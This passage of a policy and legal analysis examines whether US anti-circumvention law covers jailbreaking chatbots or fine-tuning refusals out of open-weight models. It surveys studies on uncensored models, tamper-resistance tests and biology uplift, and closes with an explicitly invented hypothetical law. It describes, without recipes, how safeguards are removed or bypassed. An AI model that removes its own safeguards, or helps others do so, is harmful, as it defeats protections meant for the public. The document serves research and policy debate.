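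The Register found that none of the five statutory factors favoured the exemption. The first three weighed against it because it would not make copyrighted works meaningfully more available, including for education or research. The fourth, which concerns the market for the works, was neutral. Under the open-ended fifth factor, she worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that research outside its terms was illegal, when it probably was not.

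### Why some supporters called it a partial win

To get an exemption, the supporters had to argue that section 1201 prohibited their own work. Lawyers for copyright owners had reason to argue that the section did not, although they usually prefer a broad reading of the law.

Kevin Li, who represented NTIA at the hearing, asked the opponents whether a jailbreak prompt would violate section 1201 if there were no exemption. Taylor said no, Ayers doubted it, and Englund thought the record was too incomplete for him to say. Geiger answered that it would if the prompt got past a safeguard and revealed a protected work. He said that if it was not a violation, that would be "an excellent thing" for the opponents and the Office to clarify in writing.

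Six months later the Office did so, which is why the Center for Cybersecurity Policy could call the refusal a partial win. If a company accuses a researcher of circumvention for opening a second account or writing a jailbreak prompt, she can now cite several pages of analysis by the government's copyright experts. Unlike an exemption, the analysis does not expire after three years, and she can rely on it without meeting any conditions.

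It is also less secure than an exemption, which would have lifted the ban itself. A court could reject the Register's view of what counts as circumvention. She also qualified that view repeatedly, writing that the law was "unlikely" to apply and that she was judging only the record before her. In a footnote, she added that she was not endorsing researchers' opening new accounts in breach of a company's terms.

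Companies can still suspend researchers, keep their fees, sue them for breach of contract or accuse them of hacking under other laws. The exemption would not have prevented this, as Geiger acknowledged when he said that companies would keep every right to police their platforms. The refusal did leave researchers without a clear rule for studying harms other than security flaws. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) described the request in its headline as one for security research, but security research already had an exemption, and supporters wanted the new one to cover research into other harms.

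NTIA had suggested helping AI red-teamers without a new exemption, by interpreting "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing rule to include at least some biased, discriminatory or infringing outputs. The Register declined, writing that nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and that it was unclear whether the evidence would have justified doing so. The change would probably not have helped much, because anyone who had to break a real access control to test a company's online chatbot would still have needed the company's permission, as conventional security researchers do.

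### What the record said about downloadable models

The Register discussed open-weight models only briefly in the recommendation, when deciding which systems to consider. Supporters had cited research on two of them, Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna, but had not identified any instance of section 1201 or anything else hindering that research. The academics explained in their own paper that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's models because researchers could download the weights and work on their own machines, where no company could close their accounts for violating its usage policy.

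The account requirements and rate limits that the supporters complained about do not exist for a model running on a researcher's own computer. The Register thought that only the safeguards against harmful answers might matter outside online services, and she had too little evidence about those to extend the class. She therefore never ruled on whether stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model counts as breaking an access control. Her doubts about safety training suggest that it does not, but she was discussing a different kind of system.

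The supporters had mentioned open models to show how much harder it was to study closed ones, which helped to defeat any claim that researchers needed an exemption for open models. The comparison is useful evidence that in 2024 people could test downloadable models without asking anyone. If a new law banned altering such models, researchers would have little trouble proving that the law was what stopped them. The petition about online services failed because its supporters had not proved this.

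### The next opportunity

The Register invited researchers to return in the next cycle if they could show that section 1201 had affected or would affect their work. She also suggested that Congress might wish to act and that other agencies might have the authority to help.

The U.S. Copyright Office's page for the tenth cycle names the subject of only one area, repair, so it doesn't show whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. If the security research exemption is renewed, AI researchers would keep the protection they already have when they look for security flaws until October 2030. Anyone who wants broader protection will need testimony that was missing in 2024, from a researcher who abandoned a project or received a legal threat because of section 1201 itself.

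## Does anti-circumvention law reach changes to released weights?

Suppose a student downloads an open-weight chatbot and fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The Register did not rule on a case like this in 2024, and no American court appears to have done so since.

In August 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts let record companies add a section 1201 claim to their lawsuit against Suno, which runs an AI music generator (Saylor, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*). The companies allege that Suno downloaded their recordings from YouTube using free software that got round a "rolling cipher", a regularly changing code that hides the address of each file. The order is the newest judicial account of the test for such a claim, which requires a copyrighted work, a technological measure that effectively controls access to it,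 and a defendant who circumvented that measure. A developer suing the student would have trouble showing that the weights are copyrighted, and much more trouble showing that a measure controls access to them, because the student already has them.

### Who wrote the weights?

American copyright protects only works with human authors. The D.C. Circuit held this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture that its owner said a machine had made alone. In 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the law firm Bilzin Sumberg. The D.C. Circuit did not decide how much of a work a person can leave to AI and still hold the copyright.

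In its 2023 guidance on AI-generated material, the Copyright Office asks whether a human had "creative control" over the result. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a customer giving instructions to an artist. Henderson and Lemley think a company training a model is in much the same position. Its engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 0.2.

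Like model weights, compiled software is a long string of numbers that nobody typed, yet courts protect it. This comparison is awkward for Henderson and Lemley, who answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, while weights are not translated from anything a person wrote. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, leave open whether the trainers' choices amount to authorship.

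Developers might have a better claim to the part of the model that the student changed. Their staff decide what a model should refuse and select examples to teach it, which is more deliberate than scraping the web. But Henderson and Lemley consider a similar case, in which researchers train a model to hold a particular political viewpoint, and still find the human contribution too remote from the resulting weights.

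A developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data. The law protects a creative selection or arrangement even if the compiler owns none of the contents, though in 1991 the Supreme Court refused that protection to an ordinary telephone directory. Taking everything available on the web is hardly a creative selection. Careful filtering might be, and Franceschelli and colleagues think the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning are more likely to qualify. But the copyright would cover the dataset, so the developer would still have to show that the weights are substantially similar to it, and they rarely will be.

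### Books inside the file

The remaining argument is that weights contain copies of the works a model learned from. Researchers can get some models to reproduce long passages of particular books almost word for word, which shows that the weights encode those passages in some form. That doesn't settle whether the weights are a "copy" in the legal sense. The Copyright Office took the view in its 2025 report on AI training that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) points out that the Office had no case to support this.

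Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. A Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. The High Court in London found that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The Munich decision is under appeal, and the London case received permission to appeal in December, according to the law firm CMS. No American court had decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026. They expect American judges to find a copy only if the work is easy to extract, so the answer could differ from book to book within one model.

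This does little to help the developer against the student, because the copyright in a memorised novel ordinarily belongs to the novelist or her publisher, and section 1201 protects measures that require the copyright owner's authority. A developer could train a model to memorise text the company wrote and then claim that the weights contain it. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would argue this in court, because copyright owners suing AI companies use the same argument to show that the models are illegal.

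Meta has acted as though it held copyright in its weights. In March 2023 it sent takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model, using a part of the DMCA separate from the anti-circumvention rules. It gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices, so the episode left its copyright claim untested.

### What a refusal keeps out

In the statutory text from the U.S. Copyright Office, an access control "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before anyone can reach the work. The student can open the file, read every number in it, copy it and run it without any of these. The model's refusals occur only when somebody runs it and types a question, and they withhold certain answers without restricting access to the weights.

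The closest precedent is a case about printer toner. Lexmark's printers checked for a code from the cartridge, so that only Lexmark's cartridges would work. Static Control sold chips that supplied the code for other makers' cartridges, and Lexmark sued, arguing that the check controlled access to the copyrighted software in the printer. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because anyone who bought the printer could read the software straight from its memory without passing the check. The judges compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

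The student's case is stronger than Static Control's, since the developer published the weights for people to download and use.

Henderson and Lemley reach the same result, but like the Register, they rely partly on how easily users get past safety training. That reason is weaker than it looks, because courts treat DVD encryption as an access control even though software that breaks it is available. As Saylor explains, a measure doesn't have to keep everybody out, but it does have to control the ordinary way of getting to the work. Even refusals that no prompt could defeat would not control access to a file on the student's own disk.

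A December 2025 ruling supports the same conclusion. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a publisher complained that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt files, which ask automated programs to stay away from a website. *U.S. Courts Step-In to Rule on Digital Copyright* (law.co.il, 2025) reports that Judge Stein compared these files to a "keep off the grass" sign. A model's refusal does more than a sign, because the user doesn't get the answer. But the refusal does not block access to an existing copyrighted work, since the answer doesn't exist until the model generates it and generally has no human author.

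Memorised text is the exception, because if a developer owned the copyright in a novel and trained its model not to recite it, the refusal would keep users from a copyrighted work. The law might still not protect that refusal, since the ban on the act of circumvention doesn't cover measures that only prevent copying. Suno makes this argument about YouTube's cipher, since anyone may listen on YouTube for free. Judge Saylor replied that he needed to know more about how the cipher works before deciding.

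### Removing, bypassing and impairing

The student would find it harder to deny circumvention than the chatbot researchers whose petition failed in 2024. They typed clever prompts without changing the system, while she changed the weights so that the model stopped refusing. The statute's definition of circumvention includes the word "remove", which would fairly describe what she did if the refusals were an access control.

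She might answer that the developer authorised it. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, provides that users own the modifications they make, which implies that they may make some. But permission to use a work does not always include permission to break its lock. The video service VidAngel argued that it had lawful access to the films on its discs because anyone could watch them on a licensed player. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this did not authorise VidAngel to decrypt the discs with other software.

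### Does the student have to infringe anything?

Courts also disagree about whether breaking an access control is unlawful when it has nothing to do with copyright infringement.

Chamberlain sold garage door openers that used a changing radio code. Skylink sold a universal remote control that could open the doors without using that code. Chamberlain sued under the tool ban, because the opener ran on copyrighted software. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink in 2004. It held that the circumvention had to bear a reasonable relationship to the rights that copyright protects, and a homeowner who opens her own garage doesn't infringe copyright. *Lexmark*, decided the same year, depended on whether the software was already accessible, so the main opinion didn't need to settle whether such a relationship is required.

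The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in 2010, holding that section 1201 gives copyright owners a separate right to prevent access, whether or not anyone infringes. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. The game's publisher, Blizzard, used software called Warden to detect such programs and shut them out. MDY then redesigned Glider to escape detection, as Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011) recounts. The court held that MDY had violated the tool ban.

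The circuits remain split. Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) wrote in May, in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims*, that the Ninth Circuit permits claims based on circumvention alone and the Federal Circuit does not. Under the Federal Circuit's reading, the student would probably win even if the refusals were an access control, provided her licence let her alter the model. That reading would also make the triennial rulemaking largely unnecessary, because exemptions are for people whose uses don't infringe. The Ninth Circuit's reading is less favourable to her, and many of the largest American developers are in California, which is in that circuit.

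Anti-circumvention law still requires a lock that controls access to the work, and the Ninth Circuit looked for one by considering the parts of World of Warcraft separately. Warden did not control access to the game's code, which players already had on their hard drives, or to its individual pictures and sounds, which they could get at without logging in. It did control access to what the court called the dynamic elements, meaning the live experience of moving through the game's world. Patent Arcade's *Dynamic and Nonliteral Elements Win Protection in Blizzard Copyright Suit* explains that players could have that experience only while connected to Blizzard's servers.

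This gives a developer its best argument. The developer could concede that the weights are as open as the code on a player's hard drive, but argue that the protected work is what the model does when it runs. On this view, safety training guards part of that behaviour as Warden guarded the live game, and the student removed the guard. The statutory word "remove" fits what she did, and the Ninth Circuit wouldn't ask whether she had infringed anything. At least one company has already brought a DMCA claim over malicious prompts. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, accused a rival of using stolen credentials and dozens of such prompts to copy its system.

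The comparison fails because the guards protect different things. Blizzard's artists and writers created the world that players saw, and Blizzard's servers delivered it. The student's model runs on her own computer, and most of its answers express nothing that anyone at the developer wrote. To accept the argument, a court would have to treat a model's tendency to answer in certain ways as a copyrighted work, which goes well beyond *MDY*. The argument is unlikely to succeed, but it isn't frivolous, and a lawyer's letter making it could unsettle a researcher much as the recording industry's letter unsettled Felten in 2001.

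### Locks that a developer could add

A developer could improve its position by encrypting the weights. Suppose it publishes a file that only its own free program can decrypt and run. The student extracts the key, or writes software that unlocks the file another way, to fine-tune the weights. This is close to the DVD cases, and section 1201 would apply if the file contains a copyrighted work. It wouldn't matter that the official program is free. Saylor observed that DVD encryption would still be an access control if the studios gave away a player with every disc.

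If the weights had no copyright, the developer might encrypt them together with the code that runs them, which is probably copyrighted. Breaking the encryption would then also give access to a copyrighted program. Judges might resist a claim that used a little copyrighted code to protect a large number of uncopyrighted weights, but the statute's wording could allow it.

In this example, the violation would be decrypting the weights. If the official program let users fine-tune the model while keeping the weights encrypted, someone could train away the refusals without breaking the encryption. Anyone who downloaded a copy that someone else had decrypted would also have no encryption to break, although copying the file might infringe any copyright in it. And a model that people may run but not alter is not an open-weight model in the usual sense.

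Anti-circumvention law would protect weights tied to particular hardware in some cases but not others. In a 2020 Fifth Circuit case, a company's software stored oil and gas drilling data in a database, which customers could query through an interface that worked only with a USB dongle plugged in. A competitor opened the database directly with an open-source program. The court held that the dongle did not effectively control access, because the database could be opened without it. For the same reason, a check for an approved chip in a model's official program would not effectively control access if the weights were stored on disk in a common format. If the weights were encrypted and only the chip held the key, the analysis for encryption would apply instead.

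A click-through condition would do the least to bring changes to weights under anti-circumvention law. Anyone who wants Llama from Meta's official source has to accept its terms. Suppose the student ticks a box promising not to remove the safety training, then downloads the model and removes the training. She has broken her promise, but she got the model through the authorised process. Saylor restated in the Suno case that logging in with a valid password against the owner's wishes is not circumvention, and neither is what she did.

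Breaking a licence term may still matter under copyright or contract law. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit held that violating a software licence infringes copyright only if the term is a condition of the licence and the violation involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Breaking any other term is a matter of contract law. Blizzard's rule against automated play was one of these other terms, so players did not infringe its copyright by using Glider.

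### Writing a ban

If section 1201 doesn't cover what the student did, the Librarian has nothing to exempt her from. A petition to fine-tune ordinary open weights would fail as the AI research petition did in 2024, no matter how useful the work was. A legislature would have to prohibit changes to models before anyone could seek exemptions for them.

A law against removing a model's safety training could not simply borrow the wording of section 1201. The encryption on a DVD is separate from the film, and a person who breaks it usually knows she is doing so, whereas a model's refusals come from the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic. Because fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident, a ban on "impairing" it could apply to a hospital that only wanted better discharge summaries. Legislators could require proof of intent, which is often hard to get, or limit how far a model's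 refusal rate may fall on a standard test, which someone would have to choose and keep current.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whose permission counts. Under section 1201, a film studio may authorise anyone it likes to decrypt its discs, because the law protects the studio's interests. If a law on model changes is instead meant to keep models from helping someone make a poison, the developer's consent to removing safeguards doesn't reduce that risk.

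Requiring developers to encrypt their weights would let the existing ban on circumvention restrict changes to them, but only to the extent that the files contain copyrighted works. It would also let developers block changes they disliked for commercial reasons, much as the companies in *Lexmark* and *Chamberlain* tried to use section 1201 against cheaper toner and remote controls.

Congress passed the 1998 ban on circumvention to protect creative works from piracy. That purpose gives little support to a ban on altering weights that a developer has chosen to give away. Supporters would need to justify such a ban on other grounds, with evidence that people do more harm with modified models than they could have with the originals.

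## What is known about the benefits and harms of modifying open-weight models?

If Congress banned some changes to open-weight models and let people petition for exceptions, the petitioners would have to file their evidence first. They could easily prove that many people modify models, but it would be harder to prove how much those people benefit. Opponents would have a similar problem, because altered models are much easier to count than the harm they cause.

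### How many people modify models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps which models were built from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open models. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants. Descendants include fine-tuned versions, mixtures of several models, and copies that were only compressed to fit a smaller computer, so counting them exaggerates how many people have taught a model anything new.

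*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models, leaving out most repackaged copies. These models had 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which run on a good laptop. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and a company that downloads a model once may serve thousands of customers with it.

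Lambert and Brand reported that by February 2026, 69% of new modified versions were built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, up from 1% two years before. If the law required a developer's consent to alter a model, people would therefore often need the consent of a Chinese company. Lambert and Brand did not publish a total for modified versions.

People also build on each other's changes. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice. An exemption that didn't cover sharing could end this collaboration even where nobody thought the changes were dangerous.

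Counts like these give little information about what the models are for, because a model that writes hospital discharge summaries counts the same as one that tells jokes.

### What fine-tuning gains

A petitioner would have to show that the modified model does some job better than the original. Two useful measurements come from research into possible harms.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The researchers trained language models from scratch on text from which they had removed medical documents. They then fine-tuned the models on biomedical papers and counted how much text each needed to predict unseen papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. A model with about a billion parameters needed roughly 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a short novel. The experiment shows how quickly fine-tuning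 can teach a model a subject. But this model started with unusually little medical knowledge, and predicting the text of medical papers does not show that a model could help a patient.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a much more capable model, gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be as good as possible at biology. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing questions. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that task. Legitimate biologists would want these skills too, so the result could support either side of a rulemaking.

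Neither experiment replaces the evidence a hospital ought to file. The hospital ought to compare the original and adapted models on its own discharge summaries and have doctors judge the results. A group adapting a model to a language the developer neglected would need a similar comparison, judged by people who speak that language. A small comparison need not cost much. It would also have to include the best approved alternative, because the Register narrowed the phone unlocking exemption in 2012 once customers could buy unlocked phones.

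### Research that needs the weights

Safety researchers can make a more direct case, because some of their experiments consist of modifying models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced of its time.

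For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to weaken the safeguards of 21 open-weight models in nine ways, searching dozens of settings for the most damaging version of each model. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. They counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost most of its knowledge poses little threat. All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74 for harmful answers.

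Because they had the weights, the researchers could run these experiments without anyone's permission. They might have been able to run some of them through a company's interface, if the company had agreed. A ban on weakening safeguards would have prohibited almost all of their tests.

Developers seldom publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one advanced open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. For other models, the public depends on outsiders to find out how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning.

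### Models without safety training

People can remove the safety training from released models at low cost, and many share the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 modified models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies that other people had made for use on ordinary computers. For most of that period, people published about 89 new modified models a month, not counting copies. The rate rose to about 338 after someone released a tool in late 2025 that automated the removal.

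*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 such models from an earlier search of more than 700,000 language models. The two totals differ partly because 10a Labs separated originals from copies. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, though a few very popular models may account for much of that. Hugging Face had marked only about one in six of them as unsuitable for some audiences.

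The downloads show substantial demand for models that don't refuse requests, but these models made up less than 2% of those searched. A ban on all fine-tuning would therefore mainly affect people who fine-tune models for other purposes.

The models also vary in how often they comply with requests. 10a Labs cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. A downloaded model may therefore still refuse some of what its user asks.

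To learn what people did with these models, 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found 1,643 programs that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The researchers classified 411 programs (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

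Opponents would probably cite the 25% figure in their filings, but it has limitations. An AI model sorted the programs, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgments or measured how often it was wrong. The malicious category was also broad, since it included programs producing content that exploited the lack of safeguards. And publishing a program doesn't mean that anyone has used it to attack a victim. But the search may also have missed malicious programs, because it covered only public code and criminals have good reason to keep theirs private.

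Some people have ordinary reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, as the ambiguous programs illustrate. For example, a tester hired to break into a company's network may need help that a cautious model withholds. 10a Labs did not estimate how many users had such reasons.

The clearest documented harm from modifying open-weight models is synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, and other researchers. People are already using these models to commit this crime. Modification probably adds a good deal to the harm, since a company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block such requests and report the customer. This evidence is much less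 relevant to modifying text models, so opponents who wanted to ban both kinds of modification would need to prove each case separately.

### How long safeguards last

If developers could make safeguards that survived fine-tuning, a ban on removing them would matter less. The two main approaches researchers have tried are training the model to keep refusing after fine-tuning and preventing it from learning dangerous material at all.

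Defences against tampering have mostly failed under independent testing. Five of the 21 models in TamperBench came with such defences, and Hossain and colleagues applied seven more to other models. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. In one of the five, the defence reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model scored 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though the few larger ones were no harder to alter. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of new defences often report that their defences survive thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

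Hossain and colleagues also confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, so regulators have a reason to ask petitioners to retest a model after modifying it.

The second approach looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. An automated search first flagged documents containing words associated with biological threats. In some versions, a small AI model then reviewed the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models performed as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered text. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300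 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a document or through a search tool, and more training data cannot fix this. O'Brien and colleagues found that another defence helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents.

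Measuring resistance in steps can also make it seem stronger than it is. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that undoing the filtering in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100 in rented computing. This estimate assumes the attacker has the skill and already has a suitable collection of text, which may be the harder thing to get.

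Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of language. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. When the team removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at tasks involving viruses, while their performance on other proteins barely changed. The loss was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, and it cost at most about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

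Glarou and Jaggi tried to improve on filtering. They trained a model on text without medical documents, but regularly paused to adjust its weights so that it got worse at predicting some of the removed documents. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, about twenty times as many as after filtering alone. That is still only about a ten-thousandth of the text originally used to train the model. The advantage grew with model size, so the method may work better at larger sizes that nobody has tested.

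The treatment also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Protecting a model this way makes it harder for anyone to teach it the protected subject, including a petitioner with a good reason. If that subject were virology, a vaccine laboratory would have to ask permission to undo the protection, which is what the developer had tried to prevent.

### Does AI help novices do dangerous things?

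Even a model without safeguards is dangerous only if it helps someone do something they otherwise couldn't. Researchers call this help "uplift", and most of the public research on it is about biology.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

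Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference could have been due to chance. They also tended to get further through the other tasks before they stopped. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

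This trial is too weak to prove that AI doesn't help novices make viruses, though opponents of a ban might cite it as proof. So few people finished that the researchers would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also used closed models rather than modified open-weight ones. The companies' safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) were switched off, which makes the trial a little closer to using a model without safeguards. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial didn't test whether AI could help someone obtain them. Nor did it test trained biologists, who might get more from the same advice.

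AI helped novices much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biosecurity questions and design problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so the results may depend heavily on who they were.

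Together, the two studies suggest that a model's knowledge is a poor predictor of what a beginner can do with it in a laboratory. Before they learned the results of the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

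### Compared with what?

A would-be attacker who can't get a modified model can still use the web, closed models and unmodified open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the marginal risk of an open-weight release as how much it increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A rulemaking on modification would need a narrower comparison, between the modified model and the version its developer released. If the original would have given an attacker the same help, banning the modification would not reduce the risk.

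Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that safeguards make less difference than their developers intend. Their participants used publicly available models, most of them closed, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses. Such information is not the same as instructions for a weapon. Companies can also tighten their filters, and as they do, a modified model that anyone can download will give attackers more that they can't get elsewhere.

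Some recent open-weight models assist with hacking even without modification. Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations during the test. CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop software that exploits security flaws. A ban on removing these models' safeguards would therefore do little to prevent hacking.

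The most detailed public comparison is still Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss. They tried to do what an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars might do. They trained one version to stop refusing, with little loss of ability, and others to excel at biology or hacking. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while an altered version outscored human experts.

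That contrast exaggerates the effect of modification, since a persistent user can sometimes get a model to answer without altering it. In the same test, the researchers used specially worded prompts and repeated attempts to get around other models' refusals. The fairer comparison is with models that people could already use. The altered gpt-oss did worse overall at both biology and hacking than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for high risk. In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally ahead of other open-weight models, but only slightly.

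OpenAI had an interest in these results because it treated them as support for releasing gpt-oss. However, the researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add, a bias against releasing the model.

Few developers have made even this limited comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still don't measure open models systematically against what is already available. Comparing each new model only with the last can also mislead. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and a regulator who approved each small increase might never see a reason to stop.

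### Missing comparisons

None of the uplift studies compared people using an original open-weight model with people using the same model without its safeguards. That comparison would show whether removing refusals makes people more capable of causing harm, which is the claim a ban would rest on. The evidence is also becoming outdated quickly, because the novices in both biology studies used models from 2025, and today's open-weight models are more capable than some of those. Researchers have tested defences mainly on small models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, hundreds of times as many as the models in Deep Ignorance, and nobody can say with confidence how hard it would be to undo filtering in a model of that size.

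Evidence of misuse is harder to collect. A company with a closed model can search its records after an attack, but it has none for a modified model that someone runs at home. Investigators may never learn which model a criminal used, or whether he used one at all. The small number of documented cases outside image abuse could mean that harm is rare or that it is hard to trace. Under section 1201's burden of proof, that uncertainty would count against the petitioner.

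Researchers could fill some of these gaps with another randomised trial comparing three groups: one with only the web, one with an ordinary open-weight model, and one with the same model modified to remove its refusals. Someone would have to make that modification, so if Congress had already banned it, the researchers would need an exemption to gather evidence on whether the ban was justified.

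## How would petitions about modified models fare under the same tests?

This section uses an imaginary act of Congress, closely copied from section 1201, to test petitions about modified AI models. The law bans removing or weakening a released model's safeguards, even by accident, and separately bans supplying weakened models or the tools for making them. Every three years an agency hears petitions for exemptions, and the petitioners have to prove their case. The petitions, rulings and sums of money that follow are also invented.

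Three petitions arrive in the first cycle. A university laboratory wants to remove the refusals from released models to find out what a criminal could get from them. A hospital wants to fine-tune a model to write discharge summaries, and the fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals as a side effect. A programmer wants to publish a model that no longer refuses anything.

### Adapting the legal test

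Under section 1201, petitioners must show that their use is likely noninfringing, not just plausibly so. The Register can judge this because copyright law and court decisions already distinguish lawful from unlawful copying. The U.S. Copyright Office says the rulemaking should not be used for "breaking new ground" on fair use.

No similar body of law separates lawful from unlawful uses of AI models. Congress could require only that a use be lawful apart from the ban, but nearly every petition would pass, since asking a chatbot about poisons generally breaks no law. It could instead require that a use be safe, but then the whole dispute would be over the meaning of "safe", which no court has interpreted for this purpose. A more workable law would require a lawful purpose and a separate weighing of the danger to other people, and the decision would depend mostly on that weighing.

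Copyright has a weighing stage too, where the Register compares the ban's harm to users with the harm an exemption would cause. Each part of the test has a rough equivalent for models.

| What section 1201 asks about | Equivalent for models | Who would have the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A class of copyrighted works | A class of released models | Petitioners and developers |
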